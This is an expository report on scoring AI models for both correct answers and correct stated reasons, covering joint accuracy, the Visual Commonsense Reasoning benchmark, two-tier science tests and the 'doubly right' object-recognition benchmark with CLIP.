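# Evaluating models on both correct answers and correct stated reasons

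## The criterion and its four possible outcomes

Most tests of AI models only compare a model's answer with an answer key. Others also ask for a reason, and count an item as correct only when both the answer and the reason are right. Researchers have written such tests for questions about photographs, videos and documents, and for problems in mathematics and physics. They use this stricter criterion because a model can reach a right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it.

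In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by three models to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. One problem was to work out how the parameters of a mathematical model of a violin change when a player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. One of the three models answered "down", which is correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. But the model reasoned about the wrong quantity, arguing that an amplitude decreases, and the frequency happened to move the same way. A marker with only the answer key would give this solution full credit.

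### Definitions and measures

The answer is what the item asks for, such as a number, a label or a choice among options. The stated reason, also called a rationale or an explanation, is what the model gives to support that answer. It may be a sentence, a justification picked from a list, a marked region of an image or a page of working. The reference reason is the one the test's makers recorded as correct.

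A correct answer can often be supported by more than one reason. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for written explanations of answers about images, gives the question "Is the girl happy?" A model could defend "yes" by pointing to the girl's big smile or by noting that her team has just scored. If the test's makers recorded only the smile, a strict comparison would reject the second reason, although nothing is wrong with it. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a generator of logic and arithmetic puzzles, avoids this problem by accepting any different line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer. This is fair to unusual solutions, but it could also accept faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck.

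With two marks per item, each right or wrong, there are four outcomes. The usual labels come from Mao, Teotia and colleagues, in *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, and the first letter marks the answer:

| | Stated reason right | Stated reason wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | RR | RW |
| **Answer wrong** | WR | WW |

The violin solution is an RW. The opposite case, WR, is fairly common. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's mental states, every model chose a wrong answer with the reference reason more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. WR made up 13.5% of Open-Jev-2B's responses.

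Write RR, RW and so on for the number of items with each outcome, and N for the total. Then:

- answer accuracy = (RR + RW) / N
- joint accuracy = RR / N
- wrong-reason share = RW / (RR + RW)

The wrong-reason share is the fraction of correct answers that came with a wrong reason. Joint accuracy equals answer accuracy multiplied by one minus the wrong-reason share.

### Why two averages cannot replace a joint count

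Suppose a model attempts 100 items and gets 80 answers and 70 reasons right. These totals don't determine how many items it got right on both counts, because that depends on how many items have both a wrong answer and a wrong reason.

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 70 right reasons on 100 items. Joint accuracy, the share of items with both right, can be as high as 70% if every right reason accompanies a right answer. It falls to 50% if the 20 wrong answers and 30 wrong reasons all occur on different items. If the two marks are independent, meaning that reasons are right equally often among right and wrong answers, joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

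| How the errors fall | RR | RW | WR | WW | Joint accuracy | Wrong-reason share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together as far as possible | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 70% | 12.5% |
| Independently | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 56% | 30% |
| Apart as far as possible | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 37.5% |

Two models with identical averages could differ threefold in the share of their right answers that rest on bad reasons. In general, if A is answer accuracy and R is the proportion of right reasons, joint accuracy is at most the smaller of A and R, and at least A + R − 1, or zero if that sum is negative.

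The independent case is a useful benchmark. Good answers and good reasons tend to come together when joint accuracy is well above A × R, but when it is close to A × R, a right answer carries almost no information about whether the reason is right. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image persuasively conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home", and why. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 40.3% RR, 20.9% RW, 25.0% WR and 13.8% WW before any further training. It therefore gave 61.2% right answers and 65.3% right reasons, and the product of these, 40.0%, almost equals its joint accuracy of 40.3%. Phi-3.5-Vision had a joint accuracy of 39.7%, somewhat above the roughly 36.5% expected under independence.

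When both averages are high, the bounds on joint accuracy are narrow and the joint count matters less. *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that answers a visual question and picks out the view that supports the answer. On 59 test items it scored 52 RR, 5 RW, 1 WR and 1 WW. Its answer accuracy was 96.61% and its view accuracy 89.83%, so joint accuracy had to lie between 86.4% and 89.8%; it was 88.14%. The wrong-reason share is still useful for comparing systems. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6, tested on the same items without the system's extra checking stages, had an answer accuracy of 91.53%, five points lower. Its published percentages imply 12 RW items among 54 right answers, a wrong-reason share of 22%, compared with 9% for the full system. These shares are rough because there are so few items, but the two systems differ much more on reasons than on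 answers.

Joint accuracy also hides differences between models, because it counts RW, WR and WW all as failures. In *Jev-ToM*, Jev and Luna had similar joint accuracy, at 78.2% and 77.6%, but 7.5% of Jev's responses were invalid or failed outright, against less than 0.1% of Luna's. Most of Luna's failures were therefore wrong choices, while a good part of Jev's were unusable output. Publishing all the counts avoids this problem and adds one line to a table.

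### Ways of combining the two marks

Joint accuracy gives credit only when both the answer and the stated reason are correct. Many tests use a more lenient criterion, because answers and reasons can both be partly correct.

One approach multiplies graded scores. HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one passage, asks a model for an answer and the sentences that support it. Scorers compute precision (how much of what the model gave is in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference the model gave) for each part. *Bactrainus* (2025) gives the formula for the joint F1, which is the harmonic mean of the product of the two precisions and the product of the two recalls. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a mixed-language version of the test, points out that this is not the same as multiplying the two F1 scores. Suppose the reference answer is "Oslo" and the model writes "Oslo Norway",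 for a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Suppose also that its only citation is one of the two supporting sentences, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Each part's F1 is 0.67 and their product is 0.44, but the joint F1 is 0.5.

*e-ViL* gives partial credit for explanations but not for answers. Human annotators judge whether an explanation justifies the answer, and their verdicts of yes, weak yes, weak no and no earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An explanation attached to a wrong answer automatically earns zero, which removes WR as a separate outcome. *e-ViL* acknowledges that this is a simplification. The overall score is answer accuracy times the average explanation mark. Multiplying these averages is valid because the explanation average covers only items with right answers. In the invented example, by contrast, the 70% covers all reasons. Multiplying it by the 80% for answers gives 56%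 wherever the errors fall, which is correct only if right answers and right reasons are independent.

The remaining common method is a weighted sum. *MathVerse* (2024), a test of mathematics with diagrams, gave 70% of the weight to the steps and 30% to the final answer. Human markers in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) awarded up to 7 points for matching the expected steps and 3 for the answer, then deducted up to one point for each of three faults, such as repetitive reasoning.

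The table below shows scores from 0 to 1 for five invented items. The graded columns assume equal precision and recall. The weighted sum gives the reason a weight of 0.7 and omits penalties.

| Item | Both required | Product of graded scores | Fractional credit for reason | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, reason two-thirds sound | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
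| Right answer, worthless reason | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half-right answer, sound reason | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answer, sound reason | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Only the weighted sum gives credit for a right answer with a worthless reason. It gives even more credit for a wrong answer with a sound reason, which may be sensible in a mathematics class, where a slip in the last line should not cancel a page of good work. But it is a poor measure of being right on both counts, because a model with every answer right and every reason worthless would average 0.30, the same as a model that got 30% of items perfectly right and the rest completely wrong.

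Some scores that look similar measure something else. *VG-CoT* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about images, reports a "consistency score" that counts an item as a match if a right answer comes with excellent reasoning or a wrong answer comes with poor reasoning. This adds WW to RR, so a model that got every item wrong with poor reasoning would score 100%.

### True, supporting and faithful reasons

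So far, the term "right reason" has covered three different properties. A reason is true if what it describes is present in the image, the text or the mathematics. It supports the answer if someone who accepted the reason would have grounds to accept the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

A stated reason may be untrue of the image or may fail to support the answer, and either fault can easily occur without the other. *e-ViL* gives the example of "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave", which supports the answer "surfing" but would be untrue of a picture of a surfing dog. "Because it's cloudy" may be true of a seascape but does little to show that the sea is not calm. Lee and colleagues found both faults alongside correct answers. One model, whose training had rewarded only correct answers, had to decide whether an image persuades people to prepare for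 national emergencies. It correctly answered no, but mistook the first-aid kit in the picture for a "gift box". For another image, the same model argued that the picture was persuasive and then gave the correct answer, "No". Of 31 reasons from this model that misdescribed the image, 27 came with correct answers.

Faithfulness is harder to define. A closely related concept in philosophy is the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as holding between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. For example, a doctor might diagnose flu because everyone that week has had flu, then, when the patient asks, cite a positive test that had been unread in the file until that moment. The test result is true and supports the diagnosis, but the doctor didn't use it to reach the diagnosis. On causal accounts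 such as Paul Moser's, which the entry also describes, a reason has to sustain the belief, and the test result does not sustain the doctor's belief.

A marker can check a stated reason against the image to see whether it is true, and against the answer to see whether it supports that answer. Neither check examines the process that led to the answer, so joint accuracy measures truth and support at most, and often only one of them, depending on what the markers look for. Testing for faithfulness, meaning whether the reason reflects that process, requires some kind of intervention. Lee and colleagues, for example, edited images to weaken the evidence a model had cited and measured whether its confidence in the original answer fell. Their paper uses "faithfulness" for all three properties, but this report uses it only for the third.

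### Why ask for a reason at all

The simplest reason to check a model's stated reasons as well as its answer is that the answer can be right by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, the correct answer. The working did not produce the 73, so there is little reason to expect the same working to succeed on another problem.

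Shortcuts are a more systematic version of the same worry. In the persuasion task, a model judged an image persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, but people had rated the image unpersuasive. Such a rule gives correct answers only when the images that show relevant objects are also the persuasive ones. *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one step inconsistent with the text still ended in the right answer. Sometimes the model had corrected itself. In other cases it had relied on something it remembered instead of the text, which gives the right answer only when the two agree.

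*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) discusses automated pipelines in which a model reviews its own output, and includes separate tests for answers that are right for the right reason and answers that are right for the wrong reason. If the review misses reasoning that does not support its conclusion, the flawed explanation reaches the people and programs that act on it.

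One objection is that a correct answer is often all a user needs. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Meno* when he observes that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there as well as one who knows the way. Some data also support the objection. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, 130 were right and free of error, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers with an error somewhere in the reasoning. The wrong-reason share was therefore 15.6% of the 154 right answers. But in 22 of the 24, the conclusion did not depend on the error. The model had repaired the error or made it while exploring, the error concerned a side claim, or the answer did not depend on the faulty number. Only two solutions, one of them about the violin, lacked a valid argument for the answer. If only those count, the wrong-reason share drops to 1.3%,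 so strict marking can make reasoning look much worse than it is.

The objection assumes that the user already knows the answer is correct, as a test-maker with an answer key does. Someone with a new question usually doesn't know, and may have only the stated reason to help them decide whether to trust the model. In some work, the reasoning is also part of what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues mention theorem proving, medical diagnosis and financial auditing as fields where each step matters as much as the result. Answer accuracy is probably enough when a user can easily check the answer and has no use for the explanation.

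## Choosing the right justification from a list

Stated reasons are easiest to mark when the person or model being tested picks them from a list. Each question has one correct answer and one correct reason, so nobody has to judge free writing. Science teachers used tests like this for three decades before researchers gave them to AI models.

### Two-tier tests in science teaching

A two-tier item is a question about the subject followed by a list of possible reasons for the answer. In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, Treagust traces the idea to Pinchas Tamir, who proposed in 1971 that pupils should justify their choices in multiple-choice tests. In the 1980s Treagust and others turned the justification into a second multiple-choice question, at first for topics such as photosynthesis and respiration. Pupils score only if they get both parts right.

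In one item, pupils aged 14 to 16 mark as true or false the statement that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can line furnace walls because it resists heat. They then choose among four reasons. The correct one is that strong ionic forces hold the magnesium and oxide ions together. A pupil who marks "true" but attributes this to strong covalent bonds gets no credit. Treagust notes that the first part is fairly easy and the second is the real test of understanding.

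To write the wrong reasons, test writers interview pupils who have already studied the topic, or ask them for written explanations, and turn the common mistakes into options. A teacher can therefore see from a wrong choice what to correct. Treagust describes a case in which 915 pupils took a 19-item test on chemical analysis, and at least 10% of them held each of 18 misconceptions. For example, 26% thought that ionic compounds do not decompose on heating because their bonds are strong.

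The second list also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A pupil who knows nothing has a one-in-two chance of getting a true-or-false question right, but only a one-in-eight chance of also picking the right reason out of four. However, a pupil who picks a wrong reason at random still looks the same as one who firmly believes it. *A review and comparison of diagnostic instruments to identify students misconceptions* (2015), which covers 273 articles, recommends more use of three-tier and four-tier tests. In these tests pupils also rate their confidence, once in a three-tier test and separately for the answer and the reason in a four-tier test.

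### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *From Recognition to Cognition*, used the two-part format for questions about images. Their test, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), has about 290,000 questions on 110,000 film stills. Crowd workers wrote the questions, the correct answers and the reference reasons. Labels such as "person1" connect the text to people and objects in the image. One item works like this:

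1. The model receives a still and the question "Why is person1 pointing a gun at person2?"
2. It chooses one of four answers. The correct one is that person1 and person3 are robbing a bank and person2 is the manager.
3. It then chooses one of four justifications for the correct answer. The reference reason is that the background contains something like a bank vault, and person3 is waiting beside it for someone to open it.
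4. It gets credit only if both choices are right.

The paper calls the first choice Q→A (question to answer), the second QA→R (question and answer to rationale) and the combined score Q→AR. Q→AR is joint accuracy, the share of questions for which the model gets both choices right. A model that guesses at random gets 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%, on Q→AR.

### Where the wrong options come from

When people write wrong options, they often leave clues to which option is right. In one older test of story endings, the right endings tended to be longer. Zellers and colleagues avoided this by taking every wrong option from the correct answers to other questions, a method called adversarial matching. Each correct answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so an answer seen without its question has a 25% chance of being right. They chose the wrong justifications in the same way.

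The difficulty is to find wrong options that are tempting but really wrong. For each query *i* and each candidate *j*, the method calculates a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ))

Here qᵢ is the query, rᵢ is its correct response, and rⱼ is the correct response to another query. In the justification stage, the query is the question together with its correct answer. The relevance term, P_rel, is a language model's estimate of the probability that rⱼ fits the query, and it favours options that sound plausible. The similarity term, P_sim, is the estimated probability that rⱼ means the same as the correct response or that one implies the other, and it penalises options that would be correct by accident. An algorithm then gives every query a different candidate to maximise the total weight, and repeats this until each query has three wrong options. After the first round,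 it also penalises candidates that resemble the wrong options already chosen.

The number λ sets how much similarity to the correct response lowers a candidate's weight. Zellers and colleagues tried several values on crowd workers and chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for justifications, at which people still scored about 90%. Without the logarithms, the weight is P_rel × (1 − P_sim)^λ. A candidate that is 99% likely to mean the same as the correct response therefore keeps 63% of its relevance score as an answer and about 95% as a justification, so the formula does little to exclude a second good justification.

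The method also has to change the labels in borrowed sentences to fit the new image, which can produce nonsense. One wrong justification in the robbery item has person1 chasing person1. The paper's model still gave it a probability of 33%, against 49% for the reference reason.

Adversarial matching removed most of the clues in the options themselves. BERT, a language model that cannot see images, scored 27.7% on answers and 26.2% on justifications when given only the options. On four earlier tests about videos, where people had written the wrong options, it scored between 33.8% and 45.8% under the same condition, although chance was only 20%.

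### What the joint score measures

The table gives the 2018 test results, in percent. The last three columns follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Answers | Justifications | Both | Product of the two | Justification right after a right answer | Justification right after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 65 | 64 |
| R2C, the authors' model | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 68 | 67 |
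| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 93 | 89 |

Every joint score is within half a point of the product of the answer and justification scores, which is what we would expect if the two were independent. R2C was about as likely to choose the right justification after a wrong answer as after a right one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, found the same pattern in three later models, which chose the right justification about three quarters of the time whether or not they had answered the question correctly.

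The design of the test produces much of this result, so it doesn't show that the models' answers have nothing to do with their reasons. To score justifications on every item, the researchers supplied the correct answer even when the model had chosen a different one. They also trained a separate network for each stage, so the second network had no access to the first one's choice. The two stages were also separate for the human scores. Five crowd workers answered 200 questions, and five others chose the justifications. Their joint score is also close to the product of the two separate scores, which doesn't mean that people answer without reasons.

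Supplying the correct answer doesn't inflate the joint score, because an item counts only if the model had already chosen that answer. But it does change what the justification score means. In a WR item on this test, the model answered wrongly, was given the right answer and then found the reason for the right answer. It may have had no good reason for its own answer. In an extreme case, a 2019 entry on the official Visual Commonsense Reasoning leaderboard scored 17.7% on answers, worse than guessing, and 74.1% on justifications.

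Ayyubi, Tanjim and Kriegman (2019) objected in *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* that no real system can count on having the correct answer. They gave R2C the correct answer only 75% of the time and a random answer otherwise. On the validation questions, its justification accuracy fell from 67.2% to 56.4% and its joint accuracy from 43.1% to 38.2%. This is a rough simulation, since the random answers did not reflect the mistakes the model itself makes.

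They also built a version that weights the four answers by the model's own probabilities and passes the blend to the second stage. It reached 64.5% on answers, 61.1% on justifications and 40.3% on both. These figures imply that it chose the right justification after 62% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones. The gap is larger than R2C's but still small, so even with the two stages linked, a right answer only weakly predicted a right justification.

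### Matching words between answers and justifications

The 6.25% chance level only describes blind guessing, although *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, argues that it makes shortcuts extremely unlikely. BERT got both parts right 35.0% of the time without any images, more than five times the chance level. On justifications alone, it scored less than three points below R2C, which was given the images.

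Many of the clues come from overlap between the query and the correct option. In *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Ye and Kovashka (2021) give the example of a question about what person1 thinks of person2's dress. Only the correct answer mentions person1, person2 and the dress, so a model could pick it without looking at the image or knowing anything about dresses. They found that the correct option shared the most person labels with the query in 67.8% of answer items and 65.2% of justification items. Adversarial matching doesn't prevent this, because it balances how often each option is correct but not how well it matches a particular query.

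To measure how much models relied on these labels, Ye and Kovashka replaced them with pronouns in the correct options and put the label from the question into the wrong ones. The change was meant to preserve the correct option's meaning. For questions about a single person, the accuracy of four models fell by about five points on answers and six on justifications. R2C, for example, fell from 67.8% to 62.0% on justifications. For questions about groups, accuracy fell by only about two points on answers and one on justifications. Labels therefore account for some of the models' accuracy, but most of it remained after the change.

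Ye and Kovashka also hid a single word in each option, which cut accuracy by 14 to 34 points. That result is harder to interpret because they used the answer key to choose the most damaging word, and sometimes hiding that word, such as "not" or "yes", changed the option's meaning.

The justification stage has a further weakness, because the correct answer is part of the query. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the question and leaving only the correct answer barely changed models' justification accuracy. R2C's fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, and another model's from 70.5% to 70.4%. The paper concludes that the models were matching words between the answer and the justification. This is plausible, but the answers are full sentences, and an answer about robbing a bank reveals most of what the question was about,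 so a person might also do nearly as well without the question.

When the same paper replaced words with synonyms throughout the test, R2C's justification accuracy fell to 54.7%. Some of that drop is probably due to poor rewriting by the automatic tool, which turned "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", a sentence that would also confuse human readers.

Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, in which removing the image lowered the VILLA model's score by 14.9 points on answers but only 7.7 points on justifications, where it still scored 71.0%. Two other models showed similar differences. The justification stage was supposed to check whether a model had understood the scene, yet these models relied on the image less for the justification than for the answer.

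### Later scores

Models have since caught up with the 2018 human scores. The top entry on the official leaderboard, OV-Grounding from July 2024, scores 91.4% on answers, 92.8% on justifications and 85.0% on both. The human joint score is also 85.0%, but it is based on only 200 questions, so its margin of error is about five points either way.

Other high scores came from models that had trained on VCR's own questions. *GPT4RoI* (2023) reports 81.6% on both parts, and *Draw-and-Understand* (2024) reports 80.65%. OpenAI's GPT-4, given only four examples, scored 56.2% in March 2023. Training on thousands of items from the same source can teach a model about film scenes, but it can also teach the model which words tend to go together in the correct options. The leaderboard includes a few text-only models, but it doesn't give the top models' scores without the image or with reworded options,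 so it doesn't show how much of their improvement comes from understanding scenes and how much from learning word patterns.

In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) gave models only the image and question when asking them to choose a justification. This prevents the shortcut of matching the justification to the correct answer, although a model can still match it to the question. It also removes the joint score, because the model never states an answer. Three recent open models, with no training on VCR, scored 65.3%, 72.1% and 73.8% on this task.

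### Recognising a reason and producing one

Zellers and colleagues chose lists because automatic scores for free text often rated wrong machine-written sentences above correct human ones. *GPT4RoI* reported a similar problem five years later. Its team found it hard to measure whether the model's own wording matched the reasoning in the correct option, so they trained it to answer in the test's format.

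Some researchers have used the same questions without the lists. *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering* (Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues, 2020) connects an image-and-text model to the language model GPT-2 and trains the pair to write a justification for each predicted answer. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) has a model write both its answers and its explanations, and criticises earlier work for treating the task as classification.

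A model that writes its own justification can give a good reason that the test's makers did not record, but such a reason can be marked wrong when it appears on a list. In one example from the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, their model chose the right answer and then a justification that was marked wrong but, as they point out, also explained the answer. A list also makes the task easier, because the correct reason is already there and the model only has to prefer it to three others. A model that picks the sentence about the bank vault might never have mentioned the vault if it had to write the reason itself.

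## Naming an object and the visible features that identify it

In Mao and colleagues' "doubly right" benchmark, a model has to name the object in a photograph and a visible feature that identifies it. The model chooses the feature from a list of up to 5,810, which includes the features of every object in the test.

In a 2022 workshop version, Mao and colleagues pointed out that accidental cues can predict an object's name as well as its real features can, so accuracy doesn't show which a model uses. They collected reasons that match human perception and trained a model that could use only the attributes in those reasons to recognise objects. The full paper, posted in December 2022 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2023, instead tests existing models, which can use anything in the image.

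### Building the benchmark

Image datasets usually record what each picture shows, but not how a viewer could tell. Paying people to write reasons for thousands of pictures is expensive, so Mao and colleagues automated the work:

1. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features help to distinguish a category in a photo. For "bird" it listed feathers, a beak, two legs and two wings.
2. They searched Google Images for the category together with each feature, for example a peacock with a crest of feathers on its head. They took the top 50 results and removed duplicates and incorrect images.
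3. They recorded the category as the correct answer and the feature in the search phrase as the reference reason.

They did this for the category names of six well-known datasets and added a plus sign to each dataset's name. CIFAR-10+ has 10 categories, 63 features and 2,201 images. ImageNet+ has 1,000 categories, 5,810 features and 271,016 images. They kept 20% of the images in each dataset for testing.

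Some of the features GPT-3 listed are poor reasons for naming an object. It listed sushi rice and nori for sashimi, which is raw fish served without rice. For a kimono, it listed that women often wear one on special occasions, which a photo of a kimono can't show.

### Scoring five sentences at a time

Mao and colleagues tested a model called FLAVA and five versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image and a sentence each into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how close the two vectors are. It doesn't write text. It learned from 400 million images with captions.

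For this test, CLIP compares each image with sentences of the form "This is a photo of X because there is Y", one for every combination of category and feature. There are 630 such sentences for CIFAR-10+ and 5.81 million for ImageNet+, most of them absurd. The model's answer is the category that appears most often in the five closest sentences, and its reason counts as right if the reference reason appears in any of them.

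Suppose three of the five sentences for a picture name a volcano, one a mountain and one a geyser, so the answer is "volcano". If the reference reason is smoke rising from the crater, one mention of that smoke is enough for an RR. As the paper states the rule, the mention could even come from the sentence about the geyser.

Random guessing would almost never get both the category and the reason right. On CIFAR-10+, five random sentences would give the right category one time in ten and include the reference reason with probability 1 − (62/63)⁵, or 7.7%, so both would happen about 0.8% of the time. On ImageNet+, the chance of both would be about 1/1,000 × 5/5,810, or less than one in a million.

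A model that recognises the object and names features from that category's list, without checking for them in the image, would do far better. CIFAR-10+ has 6.3 features per category, so any five would include the reference reason about 79% of the time. For ImageNet+ the figure is 86%. Both figures would be somewhat lower if categories share features, because each category's list would then be longer. With seven features per category, five would include the reference reason 71% of the time.

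### What CLIP got right

These results are dated, since CLIP is several years old and today's multimodal models can write their own reasons. The table shows the results for three of the six models, in percent. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Test set and model | RR | RW | WR | WW | Answer accuracy | Wrong-reason share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+, FLAVA | 29.44 | 53.04 | 5.83 | 11.68 | 82.5 | 64 |
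| CIFAR-10+, CLIP-B/32 | 36.98 | 46.71 | 9.00 | 7.30 | 83.7 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10+, CLIP-L/14 | 42.57 | 44.52 | 7.06 | 5.84 | 87.1 | 51 |
| ImageNet+, FLAVA | 0.40 | 28.31 | 3.58 | 67.70 | 28.7 | 99 |
| ImageNet+, CLIP-B/32 | 0.68 | 42.69 | 3.87 | 52.76 | 43.4 | 98 |
| ImageNet+, CLIP-L/14 | 0.72 | 50.00 | 4.34 | 44.94 | 50.7 | 99 |

The best model, CLIP-L/14, did far better than random guessing on both sets. But about half of its right answers on CIFAR-10+ and nearly all of them on ImageNet+ came with a wrong reason. For example, CLIP recognised a castle "because there is a wading bird" and a frog because of its long ears.

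On CIFAR-10+, CLIP-L/14's joint accuracy is close to the 43.2% we would expect if answers and reasons were independent. On ImageNet+, the model gave the reference reason with only 1.4% of its right answers but with 8.8% of its wrong ones. The scoring may explain this. When the match depends mostly on the feature, the five closest sentences can pair the right feature with five different categories, so the vote for the category fails. When it depends mostly on the category, the sentences pair the right category with five features that have little to do with the picture.

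The paper is inconsistent about which model scored best. One table lists 42.57% and 0.72% under CLIP-L/14, but the text attributes them to the larger CLIP-H/14. A second table also gives the same four CIFAR-10+ figures for H/14. L/14 seems more likely, because Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *ECOR*, used L/14 on the same benchmark and report the same 42.57%, although they may have copied the number.

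### The why prompt

Mao and colleagues then trained CLIP to give better reasons. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches and processes each one as a small vector called a token. They added more tokens, which they call a "why prompt", and trained only these. Three tokens were enough for CIFAR-10+, but for ImageNet+ they used 30 in each of the network's 12 layers.

Training adjusts the tokens to minimise a contrastive loss, which is low when each image is closer to its own sentence than to the others:

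L = −E[ yᵢⱼ log( exp(cos(zᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ) ]

Here zᵢ is the vector of image i, tⱼ is the vector of sentence j, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is higher when their directions are closer. The label yᵢⱼ is 1 if the image and sentence belong together and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the pairs, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

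Suppose the correct sentence has a similarity of 0.30, two wrong ones have 0.29 and 0.27, and τ is 0.01. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training raises the correct sentence's similarity to 0.32, the fraction becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

Joint accuracy rose on all six test sets:

| Test set | Joint accuracy before | After | Answer accuracy before | After |
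|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57 | 70.82 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43 | 22.27 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| Food101+ | 5.73 | 25.25 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Caltech101+ | 5.99 | 23.64 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| SUN+ | 0.94 | 6.70 | 25.2 | 15.0 |
| ImageNet+ | 0.68 | 3.63 | 43.4 | 25.3 |

The ImageNet+ row starts at 0.68% instead of 0.72% because Mao and colleagues trained the smaller CLIP-B/32 on that set to save computing time.

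After training, the other outcomes on CIFAR-10+ were 18.25% RW, 6.32% WR and 4.62% WW. For ImageNet+ the paper lists 21.70% RW, 7.66% WR and 25.34% WW, but these and the 3.63% RR add up to only 58%. The printed WW is almost exactly RR plus RW, so it may be the answer accuracy entered in the wrong column. If so, the true WW would be about 67%.

On the two largest sets, the model gave better reasons but worse answers. *ECOR* makes the same criticism. Mao and colleagues report that the why prompt left accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures unchanged, at about 59%. Those pictures have no reference reasons, so that test probably scored the category alone. CLIP could apparently still recognise the objects but did worse when it had to match a category and a feature together.

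On CIFAR-10+, 79.5% of CLIP's right answers after training came with the reference reason, but a model that just recited five features from the correct category's list would score between 71% and 79%. This score therefore doesn't show whether the why prompt taught CLIP to look for a particular feature or only which features go with which object. On ImageNet+, only 14% of right answers came with the reference reason, far below the 86% that reciting would score, so CLIP was still mostly naming features from other categories' lists.

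Some of the improvement carried over to objects outside the training set. A why prompt trained on CIFAR-100+ raised joint accuracy on CIFAR-10+ by about 12 points, compared with 28 for a prompt trained on CIFAR-10+ itself. A why prompt trained on the scenes in SUN+ raised joint accuracy on food from 5.73% to 8.94%.

Mao and colleagues also asked for a second reason to support the first. For example, if four legs show that an animal is a dog, the fur on them shows that they are a dog's legs. The researchers collected 10,583 more images with such second reasons. CLIP got the category and both reasons right only 0.05% of the time, and 26.19% after training.

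### One reference reason, several visible features

A photo found by searching for "volcano" and "smoke" will often also show a crater and a cone-shaped mountain. All three identify a volcano, but the benchmark records only the smoke. A model that mentions the crater and the cone gets an RW unless it also mentions the smoke.

Accepting any of five sentences reduces this problem, since most categories have only six or seven features. But the five sentences sometimes repeat a reason. In one published example, CLIP's top three reasons for a volcano were "lush, green vegetation", "lush vegetation" and "dense green canopy". In another, "a deep red color" appeared twice. The thousands of features also come from different lists, so a model can choose a true description worded slightly differently from the reference and get no credit.

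Having a single reference reason also affects training, because the contrastive loss treats every other sentence as wrong, even one that names a second feature in the same picture. Training therefore partly tunes a why prompt to predict which search phrase found the image.

To check the labels, Mao and colleagues showed 200 images to 20 people and asked whether the category and the feature matched each picture. On average, people judged 86.2% of the labels correct. With about one in seven labels wrong, even a model that identified every category and feature correctly would lose some points. The researchers did not ask which other features in the picture would also have served as reasons, so we can't tell from this check how many RW marks were unfair.

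### Several reference reasons and partial credit

Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025), in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, raised the average number of reference reasons per image from one to about three. They used an object detector that can search for any phrase to look for the features on the category's list, and kept each one it found with a confidence above 0.1. People supervised the process to catch mistakes.

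The new scores give partial credit. Let a be the fraction of reference reasons that the model names. If the category is right, the image adds a to RR and 1 − a to RW. If the category is wrong, it adds a to WR and 1 − a to WW.

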